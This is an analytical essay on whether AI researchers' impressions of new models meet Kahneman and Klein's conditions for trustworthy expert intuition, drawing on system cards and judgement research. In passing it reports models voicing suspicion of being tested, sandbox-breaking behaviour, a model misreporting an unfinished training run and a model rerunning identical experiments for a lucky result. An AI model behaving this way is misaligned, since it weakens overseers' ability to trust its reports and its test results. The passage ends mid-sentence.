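# Whether Researchers' Impressions of New AI Models Meet the Conditions for Trustworthy Expert Intuition

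## How researchers' impressions enter the assessment of a new AI model

A frontier model is an AI model with general capabilities at or near the highest available when its developer makes it. The best known in 2026 are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text, then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with tools. Because developers don't design a model's abilities one by one, they have to find out after training what it can do, how it behaves with ordinary users, and whether it could help someone do serious harm. They do much of this work before release and usually report the results in a system card, a document that describes their tests and judgements of the model.

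Many of those judgements rest on scores, but some rest at least partly on the impressions of people who used the model. A hands-on impression is a judgement someone forms by using a model, without a scored test or a stated rule. People in the industry often call these impressions "vibes", and OpenAI has used the word in an official account of its own review process.

### The stages of an assessment

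Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release largely because of its skill at hacking. The model's *System Card* (2026) contains examples of all the usual assessment methods. Scored tests count how many of a fixed set of problems the model solves. On Cybench, a public collection of hacking challenges, Anthropic ran the model ten times on each of 35 problems. In red teaming, or adversarial testing, experts probe the model for dangerous help or bad behaviour. Two specialists with a background in chemical weapons defence did this for chemistry. An uplift trial measures how much the model helps people with a task. Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack, and no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Companies also assess models through ordinary use. Anthropic's staff had an early version from February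 24, 2026, six weeks before the card came out, and used it extensively in their daily work.

These methods overlap. The red teamers followed an organised procedure, but they still had to judge, from using the model, how its scientific help compared with that of written sources and human experts of varying skill.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the clearest source on the place of impressions in an ordinary product launch. It describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT. Staff run "offline evaluations", large sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treat the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mostly cover direct harm by malicious users. For models that may be at the frontier, OpenAI also checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and brings in red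 teamers from inside and outside the company. Once a version looks like an improvement, staff give it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version.

In one hands-on stage of OpenAI's assessment, internal experts spend significant time talking to each new model before launch. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and defines them as "a kind of human sanity check" for problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. The experts are experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. They ask whether the responses feel helpful, respectful and in line with that document. OpenAI concedes that the work also involves judgement and taste.

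A vibe check, as OpenAI described it in May 2025, was mainly a check on a model's manner and conduct. Other stages assessed whether the model could help build a weapon. OpenAI published the description after launching and then withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that some of these testers had felt was slightly off. The changes it promised included giving testers' impressions something close to a veto. OpenAI would treat faults of behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and would block on qualitative signals even when A/B results looked good. It would also give spot checks more weight in the final decision and, in some cases, add an early "alpha" phase for users who volunteered to give feedback.

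### Why impressions gained weight

A saturated evaluation is a test on which models score so high that it no longer separates safe from risky levels of ability. Saturation matters most for tests that developers use to rule out a danger. For these tests, the developer picks tasks that a model would have to manage before it could be dangerous in some way. If the model fails them, it lacks a prerequisite, and the developer can set the concern aside for now. The developer learns very little from a pass, because a model that meets the prerequisites may be dangerous or nowhere near it.

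Anthropic had a set of tests like this for AI research, where a very capable model might speed up the development of its successors. It had matched some scores to the hours a skilled person would need to reach them. One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on AI chips. A 300-fold gain corresponded to 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. On a forecasting task, an error below 5.3 corresponded to 40 hours, and the model's error was 4.55. It fell short on writing a compiler, scoring 77.2% against a mark of 90%. But Anthropic concluded that the suite as a whole no longer gave evidence that the model's abilities were below the level of concern, and kept the results in the card only for comparison with earlier models. Cybench no longer gave such evidence either, because Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges on every attempt.

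Anthropic names two remaining sources of evidence. The first is trends in performance, which it calls highly noisy and backward-looking. The second is reports from its own users about the model's strengths and weaknesses, which it calls "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". In its discussion of the release decision, the company also acknowledges that its assessments of capability increasingly depend on subjective judgement.

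Anthropic says that most of the benchmarks it tracks are too easy for Mythos Preview and that the supply of harder ones is a bottleneck. Writing harder tests would also leave a deeper problem, because a formal test needs a well-defined task with a checkable answer, and the model is strongest at such tasks. Staff reported weaknesses in areas such as managing an ambiguous week of work, understanding an organisation's priorities, and research taste. Nobody has an easy way to score these, so staff impressions cover abilities that the tests don't measure.

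Scores have also become harder to interpret because some models voice suspicion that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two Anthropic models released in November 2026 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic worries that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict from tests. The problem may be smaller in ordinary work with a model, which doesn't look like a test, but that is a guess.

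### The Mythos Preview determination

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which the company must provide stronger safeguards or a fuller case that the model is safe. As of April 2026, a model counted as crossing the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one.

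Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview did not cross this line. Its main stated reason was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and explored where it could automate that work, and it did "not seem close to being able to substitute for" them, especially the more senior ones. This reads as an impression, which the card attributes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official who makes these determinations. The officer formed a qualitative judgement from dealings with employees and from watching how research was going, so a good part of it was a judgement about other people's judgements. Anthropic called the decision informed but admitted that its basis was hard to make clear to outsiders, because the model did so well on everything that could be formally tested.

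The card describes a few failures to convey the intuition. In one, the model finished some performance work and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory explanations of a technical rule that it could have checked with a single query. Staff picked these cases because they seemed representative and were easy to share. The cases help explain the officer's view but can't establish it, since a model might make all these mistakes and still speed up research considerably through some narrower strength. Anthropic considered that possibility and judged it unlikely by default.

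Some of the other evidence pointed the other way. Anthropic keeps an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, and it had recently been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the break between the two periods. This looked like the acceleration the threshold was meant to catch. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the identifiable gains came from human research done with little help from AI. It also argued that an index of past progress measures the effect of earlier models, and it cited a small staff survey. An outside group found that the model recovered four of five key insights from an unpublished research task, compared with two for its predecessor, but judged the quality of its own ideas poorly. That fits the officer's view fairly well. Still, in the central dispute, Anthropic used staff testimony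 to explain the index's faster rise. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The card has a separate section called "Impressions", the first of its kind in an Anthropic system card. The public usually learns a new model's character by talking to it. That was not possible with this model, so Anthropic collected observations from staff in various roles. People who had used the model for conversation compared its advice to a trusted friend's, and software engineers described how it behaved over long tasks. Anthropic also gave the model access to internal discussions about itself and asked it to summarise its own habits, with a warning that it tends to tell overly neat stories. The section includes some experiments as well, such as 200 conversations between two copies of each model, so its title does not quite cover all of its contents. A day after publication,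 Anthropic removed one quotation because it came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic asks readers to treat the "Impressions" section as illustrative, not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations. Elsewhere in the same document, it bases a decision about catastrophic risk mainly on staff's experience of using the model. These positions don't contradict each other, because the section mostly concerns personality and the decision concerns capability. But both draw on what colleagues noticed while working with the model, and Anthropic gives those observations very different weight in the two cases.

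### After Mythos Preview

Later cards used similar language and gave more support for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, places the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as far from substituting for them and cited internal measures that showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Both cards mention outside testing with consistent findings. The testing mentioned in the September 1 card was by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The threshold for automated AI research had changed since the earlier cards, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the update among the changes to the policy.

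Outside readers noticed how much still depended on judgement. In *Claude Opus 5*, a July review of another Anthropic card, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". He repeated the criticism in November, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, but acknowledged that the method usually leads to good decisions.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's decision to place the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". He reports that the card's central estimate was that AI progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.88, with a plausible range from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 recalculations came out at 2 or higher. The day after the card, on November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.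 Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz's objection to the card still has force, because the estimate's range includes values on both sides of the threshold. The estimate therefore cannot put the model below it, and somebody has to decide on other grounds.

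A developer can avoid the problem by treating the threshold as crossed. OpenAI did so for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it was the company's first externally deployed model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards accordingly. Anthropic does the same for known chemical and biological weapons. It found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help a novice make one, and applied its protections anyway. Impressions matter most when a developer wants to say that a danger is absent and the stronger measures can wait.

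### Four kinds of judgement

People who try out a new model are doing several different things, and skill at one need not bring skill at another.

Impressions enter an assessment most concretely when they help find a fault. During internal use, Mythos Preview told a staff member that a training run had finished. The user replied that it probably hadn't, which led the model to recheck the figures and confirm that the run was unfinished. It had mistaken the target for the progress so far, and the run's error rate was also too high for a finished one.

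Comparing two models means saying which is better or how they differ. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites testers who found that the new models communicate more clearly than their predecessors. A comparison may also combine an impression with a count. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who gave his impression that Mythos 5.2 was "astonishingly good" and added that it had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery figures in Mozilla's scans of its Firefox browser.

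To estimate how useful a model is, researchers have to guess what would have happened without it. In a trial of Mythos 5.2 on a biological research task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. Working habits affect such estimates considerably. Early testers of Mythos Preview found they could leave it to work alone on tasks lasting many hours, while some colleagues who worked with it step by step thought it was too slow and saw less benefit.

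Ruling out a danger means concluding that a model lacks some harmful capability or tendency. The determination on Mythos Preview is the most consequential example, but outsiders also rule out dangers. Reviewing an OpenAI release in April 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT 5.5* that he was not confident the published tests would detect new dangerous capabilities. He relied instead on "the gestalt", including how other people were reacting, and judged the model to be far enough from dangerous. Although one sighting is enough to establish a fault, no number of uneventful sessions can establish that a danger is absent, because that conclusion has to cover uses nobody has tried.

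In practice, these judgements build on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses that model's risk by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. Scores supported the comparison, so it didn't rest on impressions alone, but any mistake in the earlier judgement would carry over to the new one. Mowshowitz has a related fear that, because Anthropic habitually reports only what has changed since the last assessment, each small change will be dismissed and an old argument will stay in use after it has stopped being credible.

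In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from opposing schools of thought, agreed that expert intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular and the expert has learned its patterns through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Which of the four judgements about new AI models, if any, meet those two conditions?

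## The theory of when expert intuition can be trusted

Kahneman and Klein began their joint work expecting to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitive judgements went wrong, while Klein had spent much of his looking for ways to help executives rely on theirs. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reports that they ended up agreeing on most points of substance and that their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident pseudo-experts get their comeuppance, and Klein enjoys stories in which bureaucratic procedure fails. Each had started by studying a different group of professionals, and the two conditions are their explanation of why those groups performed so differently.

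### Fire commanders and nurses

Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work on real problems. In the 1980s, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed commanders of firefighting crews, who have to act before they have time to list their options. They asked about unusual incidents and examined 156 points at which a commander had made a decision. In over 80%, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do in it. Fewer than 12% showed any sign that the commander had compared options side by side, although the researchers had expected commanders to choose between two possible actions.

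The researchers built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In this model, one plausible action comes to the commander's mind intuitively, from experience, and he then deliberately checks it by imagining how it would go. If it would work, he does it. If it has a flaw, he adjusts it, and if he can't easily fix it, he moves on to the next most plausible action. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions: When can you trust your gut?*, a joint interview with Kahneman, Klein says that nobody should act on a gut feeling alone. He would treat it as an important piece of data and then evaluate it.

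Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells a case from the research. A crew sprayed water on flames in the corner of a living room, then repositioned the hose and tried again, both times without effect. The lieutenant noticed that the room had become much hotter and oddly quiet, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. A minute after they had gathered outside, the floor collapsed. The story shows what skilled intuition feels like, but it can't show how often such feelings are right, because evacuations with no collapse afterwards are less likely to be retold.

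The research on nurses goes further because it identified the cues they used. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, the 22 nurses had an average of 13 years' experience. At first they couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers discussed specific incidents with them and identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a later study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme.

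This is good evidence that the nurses were responding to something real. It is weaker evidence that they were accurate, because Kahneman and Klein don't say how many infants worried a nurse but turned out to be well. The interviews also began from incidents the nurses remembered, which probably favours successes.

It is also hard to decide who counts as an expert. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), the 14 highly experienced participants had at least five years in neonatal intensive care and a nomination from their managers. Klein's school often relies on colleagues' opinions because few workplaces have an objective measure of performance like a chess rating. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn that an astrologer may reason consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and still predict nothing. They define expertise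 as superior performance that the person can reproduce.

### Clinicians and officer candidates

The opposing school, heuristics and biases, traces its scepticism to a 1954 book by Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from success at college to violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but did better in almost every case. Meehl thought that one reason was that the clinicians tended to ignore how common an outcome is in general (its base rate).

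Kahneman read the book in 1955, when he was a young psychologist in the Israeli army, and it helped him make sense of his own work there. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes how he helped choose candidates for officer training. Eight strangers had to get over a wall using a long log, and neither the men nor the log could touch the wall. He and a colleague noted who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper. They then graded each man's capacity to lead, and they rarely felt any doubt.

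Every few months the assessors compared their grades with the judgements of commanders at the officer school, and learned that their forecasts were "better than blind guesses, but not by much". This depressed them for a while, but within minutes of meeting the next batch of candidates they again felt that they could see each man's true nature. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, meaning more confidence in a judgement than its record of accuracy justifies. Regular numerical feedback changed what the assessors believed about their forecasts in general, but had very little effect on how sure they felt about each new candidate. If an AI company showed its staff that their past impressions of models had a poor record of accuracy, they might therefore be just as confident about the next model.

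With Amos Tversky, Kahneman later showed similar failures in people with excellent training. In their first study, in 1969, they asked sophisticated statisticians, two of whom had written textbooks, how many cases an experiment needed. Those who relied on intuition chose badly and ignored rules they knew.

Part of the disagreement between the schools came from judging experts by different standards. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best practitioners in the field, while Kahneman's compare the same professional with the best formula for the available information. An experienced clinician can easily outperform a novice and still do worse than the formula, so whether an expert's intuition counts as good depends on what it is compared with.

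### Intuition as recognition

Both men accept an account of skilled intuition that came from research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly pick out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. In one of Chase and Simon's experiments, described by Larrick and Feiler, players looked briefly at a board and then tried to recall it. Masters recalled positions that occur in real games better than novices did, but they had no advantage on random boards. They had ordinary memories but a large stock of familiar positions to draw on.

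Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. On this view, the nurse who senses that an infant is ill does the same kind of thing as someone who sees that a friend is tired.

The two conditions follow from the definition, and unless both are met, a hunch can be correct only by luck. First, the cue must be connected to what the person wants to know. If infants who are about to develop an infection look exactly like the others, no amount of experience will help a nurse pick them out. Second, the person must have learned the connection. A nurse on her first day sees the same infant as a colleague with 13 years on the ward but does not recognise the warning signs.

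Kahneman and Klein call an environment "high-validity" if it has stable relations between identifiable cues and later events or the results of possible actions. The cues must exist, but the expert needn't be able to name them. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it will collapse, but a share probably gives no public sign of its future price, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. A high-validity environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at spotting a favourable bet.

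The amount of practice people need varies widely. Estimates for mastering chess run to about 10,000 hours, although Larrick and Feiler mention grandmasters who needed only 3,000, and a child learns to tell dogs from cats with very little practice. Practice also has to provide good feedback. Kahneman thinks anaesthetists have a better chance of developing good intuitions than radiologists because they discover their mistakes more quickly and clearly. Larrick and Feiler add that people stop improving if practice never stretches them, so a doctor who sees only elementary cases for 10,000 hours becomes very good at those but not at harder ones.

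An expert can also suddenly stop meeting the second condition. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding around the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. There may well have been signs of what was coming, but nobody there had had a chance to learn them.

### Why confidence is no guide

When people lack the skill to answer a question, an answer usually comes to mind anyway. Kahneman and Klein ask the reader to guess the university grade average of Julie, a graduating student who read fluently at the age of four. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading predicts university grades only weakly, so the best guess is much closer to the average. People have answered an easier question, about how precocious Julie was, and converted the answer into a grade. Psychologists call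 this attribute substitution. The army assessors made the same mistake when they had to predict leadership in combat and instead graded how candidates behaved during an hour-long exercise at a wall.

A recognised pattern and a substituted answer both come to mind quickly and without visible reasoning, and Kahneman and Klein know of no subjective marker that lets the person making the judgement tell them apart. Confidence depends mostly on how consistent the available information is, so flimsy but repetitive evidence tends to produce too much of it. According to Larrick and Feiler, when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

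The newsletter of the Brunswik Society, a group of researchers on judgement, gives the example of someone who has to judge the average temperature of an American state at a given moment but can see only the thermometers nearby. These agree with one another, which makes the person more confident, but they don't show how much temperatures vary across the state. A software engineer who judges a new AI model as a whole after trying it on twenty tasks from her own work is in a similar position. Consistent results will make her more confident, even though the tasks may all test the same narrow part of what the model can do.

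For this reason, Kahneman and Klein would judge an intuition by how regular the environment is and by the person's history of learning its rules, giving little weight to how certain the person sounds. This standard is hard to apply because assertive people are persuasive and records of that history are often missing.

### Skill in one task and none in the next

Professionals often meet the conditions for trustworthy intuition in some of their tasks but not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors may be good with hard data, such as accounts receivable, but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations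 with real expertise and occupations without it, and nurses, doctors and auditors appear on both lists.

Professionals find it hard to see where their expertise ends, and so do the people who rely on them. Kahneman regards this as one source of the illusion of validity. An intelligence analyst, for example, gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, much of it encouraging. The analyst then feels just as confident about long-term judgements, even though feedback on those is ambiguous and comes late, if at all.

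Klein has met more experts who know their limits. Engineers and weather forecasters typically resist requests for opinions outside their competence, and good doctors notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. He suggests that direct personal risk keeps such people careful. Kahneman and Klein think the two observations are compatible, because noticing an unfamiliar feature of a situation is different from knowing where a hunch came from. People with standard methods, clear feedback and something to lose seem to know the limits of their skill, while other professionals may not.

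The four judgements about AI models could easily differ in this way. A researcher who suspects that a model has misreported a training run can check the logs within minutes. After months of such checks, she may be very good at sensing when a model's account is wrong. If her employer then asks whether the model is too weak to be dangerous, she brings the same familiarity and confidence to a judgement she can't settle by checking logs.

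Feedback can also be prompt and clear but misleading. Robin Hogarth called this kind of setting a wicked environment. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining the patient's tongue with his fingers, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. The patients he suspected fell ill because he had infected them, so each case seemed to confirm his worthless intuition.

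The typhoid case adds a requirement to the second condition. The outcome must not depend on how the judge acted on the judgement, or it won't test that judgement. Safety work has a milder version of this problem. If a reviewer has a bad feeling about a model and the company restricts it, the harm she feared won't occur, whether or not she was right. A colleague who felt the model was harmless may also see nothing happen for months, and will probably take that as confirmation.

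### People against formulas

Many studies have since repeated Meehl's comparison. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of human and mechanical judgement, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63, there was no difference in 65, and the clinicians were better in 8. The mechanical method had a large advantage in tasks such as diagnosing throat infections, predicting suicide attempts and predicting which occupation someone would choose.

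Kahneman and Klein think the results mainly reflect the nature of the tasks rather than incompetence among clinicians. Most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. No study showed clinicians missing a strong, simple cue that the formula had found. People usually learn such cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback. Statistical methods are better than people at finding weak cues, and they apply them consistently. Formulas also have an advantage in extremely predictable settings, such as an airport's automatic trains, because people's attention lapses.

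The 65 draws are open to either reading. A formula that does as well as a psychologist is attractive if it is cheap and already exists. If somebody would have to build it first, the psychologist may be the better buy. Kahneman and Klein set five requirements for replacing judgement with a formula:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable and measurable criterion, so that everyone can tell what the right answer was
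- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost of building the formula
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete

Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising the formula, though they acknowledge that supervisors tend to become passive once a machine makes the decisions. Lending to individuals meets the requirements well. Formulas have largely replaced loan officers in this kind of lending, and Kahneman and Klein regard the resulting decisions as faster and fairer.

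Some of the requirements for a formula also apply to intuition, so intuition may not help when no formula is available. Without a measurable criterion or similar cases, a person has little to learn from, and the same is true when conditions change quickly. Intuition's one advantage is that it can use variables nobody has listed. The nurses used signs that nobody had yet written down, so no formula could have included them. An AI company that falls back on staff impressions because its tests have stopped working needs to know which requirement has failed. Impressions may fill the gap if the tests merely leave out something that users can see, but they have the same problem as the tests if nobody can tell afterwards what the right answer was.

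Kahneman and Klein disagree about when to use checklists. In the McKinsey interview, Klein accepts them for repetitive work such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, but thinks ambiguous situations call for expertise. Kahneman wants checklists most where validity is low, because they may limit overconfidence even if they can't prevent error. He would check, for instance, whether several reports come from separate sources. When people independently guess the number of coins in a jar, the average becomes more accurate as more people guess, because their errors cancel out. If they hear one another's guesses, earlier guesses influence later ones and the errors no longer cancel out. Employees who discuss a new model before anyone has written down a view can influence one another in the same way, so an official who surveys them afterwards may get fewer independent opinions than the number of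 responses suggests.

### An equation for judgement

Researchers can express much of this theory in an equation that comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model. Suppose that a nurse rates how ill each of 100 infants is, and that the ward has recorded the same set of cues for every infant, such as temperature and skin colour, and later learns the true outcome. A statistician fits two formulas to the cues. One predicts the outcomes and the other predicts the nurse's ratings. The nurse's accuracy, r, is the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation:

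r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- Re is the predictability of the environment. It measures how closely the first formula's predictions follow the outcomes.
- Rs is the nurse's consistency. It measures how closely the second formula's predictions follow her actual ratings.
- G is the match between the two formulas, that is, the correlation between their predictions. It is high if the nurse gives the cues roughly the weights that they deserve.
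- C is the correlation between what the first formula leaves unexplained in the outcomes and what the second leaves unexplained in the ratings. It rises above zero if, for example, she uses a valid cue that is missing from the records.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation in this form, with the two square roots written as one, and credit it to Tucker (1964). Re corresponds to Kahneman and Klein's first condition, and G to what a person gains from the second. Some invented figures, with C set to zero, show how much each matters.

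| Situation | G | Re | Rs | Accuracy (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular environment, well-learned cues | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Irregular environment, well-learned cues | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Regular environment, poorly learned cues | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

Because the terms are multiplied, a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for another. An expert who has learned everything there is to learn still does badly in an irregular environment. The equation also explains a finding by Lewis Goldberg. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 personality scales, and built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It reproduced the clinician's knowledge, including the errors, but applied it with perfect consistency, which amounts to setting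 Rs at 1. In the first row of the table, that would raise accuracy from 0.73 to 0.81.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. On average, the judges' accuracy was 0.55, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and the match 0.81. Formulas that imitated the judges were more accurate than the judges themselves, averaging 0.64, so Goldberg's result holds quite generally.

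### Are the conditions necessary?

Kahneman and Klein say that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, and the equation supports this in one sense, because accuracy can't exceed Re when C is zero. Across the 259 tasks, accuracy tended to be higher where the environment was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.40.

Surprisingly, in the same data, neither the match nor the consistency had any noticeable relation to predictability (the correlations were −0.01 and 0.08). People learned the right weights about as well in noisy environments as in orderly ones. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 version, which covers 249 tasks from 86 articles, reports the same finding. An irregular environment apparently makes learning less useful but doesn't prevent it. In field studies alone, people were more consistent in more predictable environments, which is closer to Kahneman and Klein's picture,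 but the match still had no clear relation to predictability.

If that is right, an environment's regularity is a matter of degree. Klein made a similar point about business when he told McKinsey Quarterly that most corporate decisions don't take place in high-validity environments, but that there is enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman is warier of intuition, especially for problems that are unique or nearly so. An accuracy of 0.32 is better than none, which gives Klein's view some support. But Kahneman's worry remains, because a judge with an accuracy of 0.32 may feel as confident as one with 0.73 and will often get the same deference.

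An expert may also be able to exceed the ceiling, because Re describes only the cues that the researchers recorded, and the expert may see others. The average of C was 0.17 in tasks with expert participants and 0.03 in tasks with novices, which suggests that the experts were using information the researchers had left out, or combining cues in ways a simple formula can't represent. The neonatal nurses are probably an example. A setting that looks irregular when judged by the recorded cues may be regular to someone who notices others, so a formula's low score doesn't prove that nobody can do better.

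The evidence for the second condition is mixed. Average accuracy was 0.60 in tasks where people could learn over several rounds and 0.44 where they couldn't, and a clear advantage remained after Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences in predictability. But telling people only the outcome of each judgement brought no detectable benefit, which seems to count against a theory that requires prompt, clear feedback. Information about how the cues relate to the outcome did help.

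Kahneman and Klein can fairly reply that they require feedback to be unequivocal. A single outcome in a noisy task is equivocal, because a sound judgement can easily precede a bad result. Earlier studies had found that outcome feedback helps people learn simple tasks with two cues but not complex, uncertain ones. The experiments were also short, averaging 103 rounds, and a nurse may learn things in 13 years that she couldn't learn in 103 rounds. Even so, given this result, reviewers who hear only that a launch went badly will probably learn less than those who also hear which early signs pointed that way.

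Meeting these conditions does not guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein say that, given valid cues and good feedback, people with enough talent will eventually develop it. But they also cite baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to a player's appearance. In the lens-model data, once the analysis allowed for task difficulty, participants whom the researchers classed as experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate.

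All of these figures warrant some caution. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) objects that earlier analyses of this kind didn't properly correct for measurement error and similar flaws, which may have distorted their comparisons between tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth also had to work mostly with group averages, so their data can't show whether a few individuals were excellent.

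### Tetlock's forecasters

Political forecasting is the hardest case for the theory. In a study of some fifteen years, published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein infer that the environment is at fault and call the task "simply impossible". They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody could have predicted, if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

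However, Tetlock later identified people who were skilled at forecasting political events over shorter periods. Taken literally, the 2009 paper is consistent with this, because Kahneman and Klein wrote about long-term forecasts and expected intelligence analysts to receive useful feedback on short-term ones. When a question resolves within months, fewer accidents can affect the outcome, and the forecaster soon learns whether the forecast was right. The successful forecasters also may not have been using intuition in Simon's sense. Someone who looks up base rates, does some arithmetic and revises the estimate as news comes in is reasoning deliberately, so the paper's conditions don't apply.

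Still, the later finding somewhat weakens Kahneman and Klein's argument. They inferred from the specialists' consistent failure that the environment had no usable cues. That inference is risky because, as the lens equation shows, low accuracy can come from low predictability or from cues that people have learned badly or apply inconsistently. A large group of professionals can therefore fail at a task that a few people do well. The thought experiment about the three dictators concerns a whole century and has little bearing on forecasts of whether a government will fall by the spring. Kahneman and Klein's pessimism holds up reasonably well for distant events but shouldn't be extended to political forecasting in general.

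The theory also risks becoming circular. If failure shows that an environment is irregular and success shows that it is regular, no result could count against the theory. Kahneman has used a test that avoids this problem. An investment firm gave him eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers, and he calculated the correlation between their rankings for each pair of years. If some advisers had been more skilled than others, the same people would have tended to rank near the top each year. The 28 correlations averaged 0.01, although the firm had been paying bonuses based on these results. An AI company could run the same calculation on the people whose impressions it relies on, if it recorded their judgements and later found out which were right.

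## Evidence from occupations that judge new or unfamiliar cases

Few people have judged AI models for long, but researchers have measured how accurate people's judgments are in many older occupations. Some of these occupations also involve judging things people haven't seen before, as when a test pilot flies a new type of aircraft or an interviewer meets a stranger.

### Shanteau's lists

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why decision researchers kept finding flawed judgements in experts, while cognitive scientists found experts better than novices in nearly every respect. He proposed that the two fields had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists mostly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on knowledge,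 psychological traits, thinking skills and good strategies, but also on whether the task has suitable characteristics, a factor he thought researchers had neglected.

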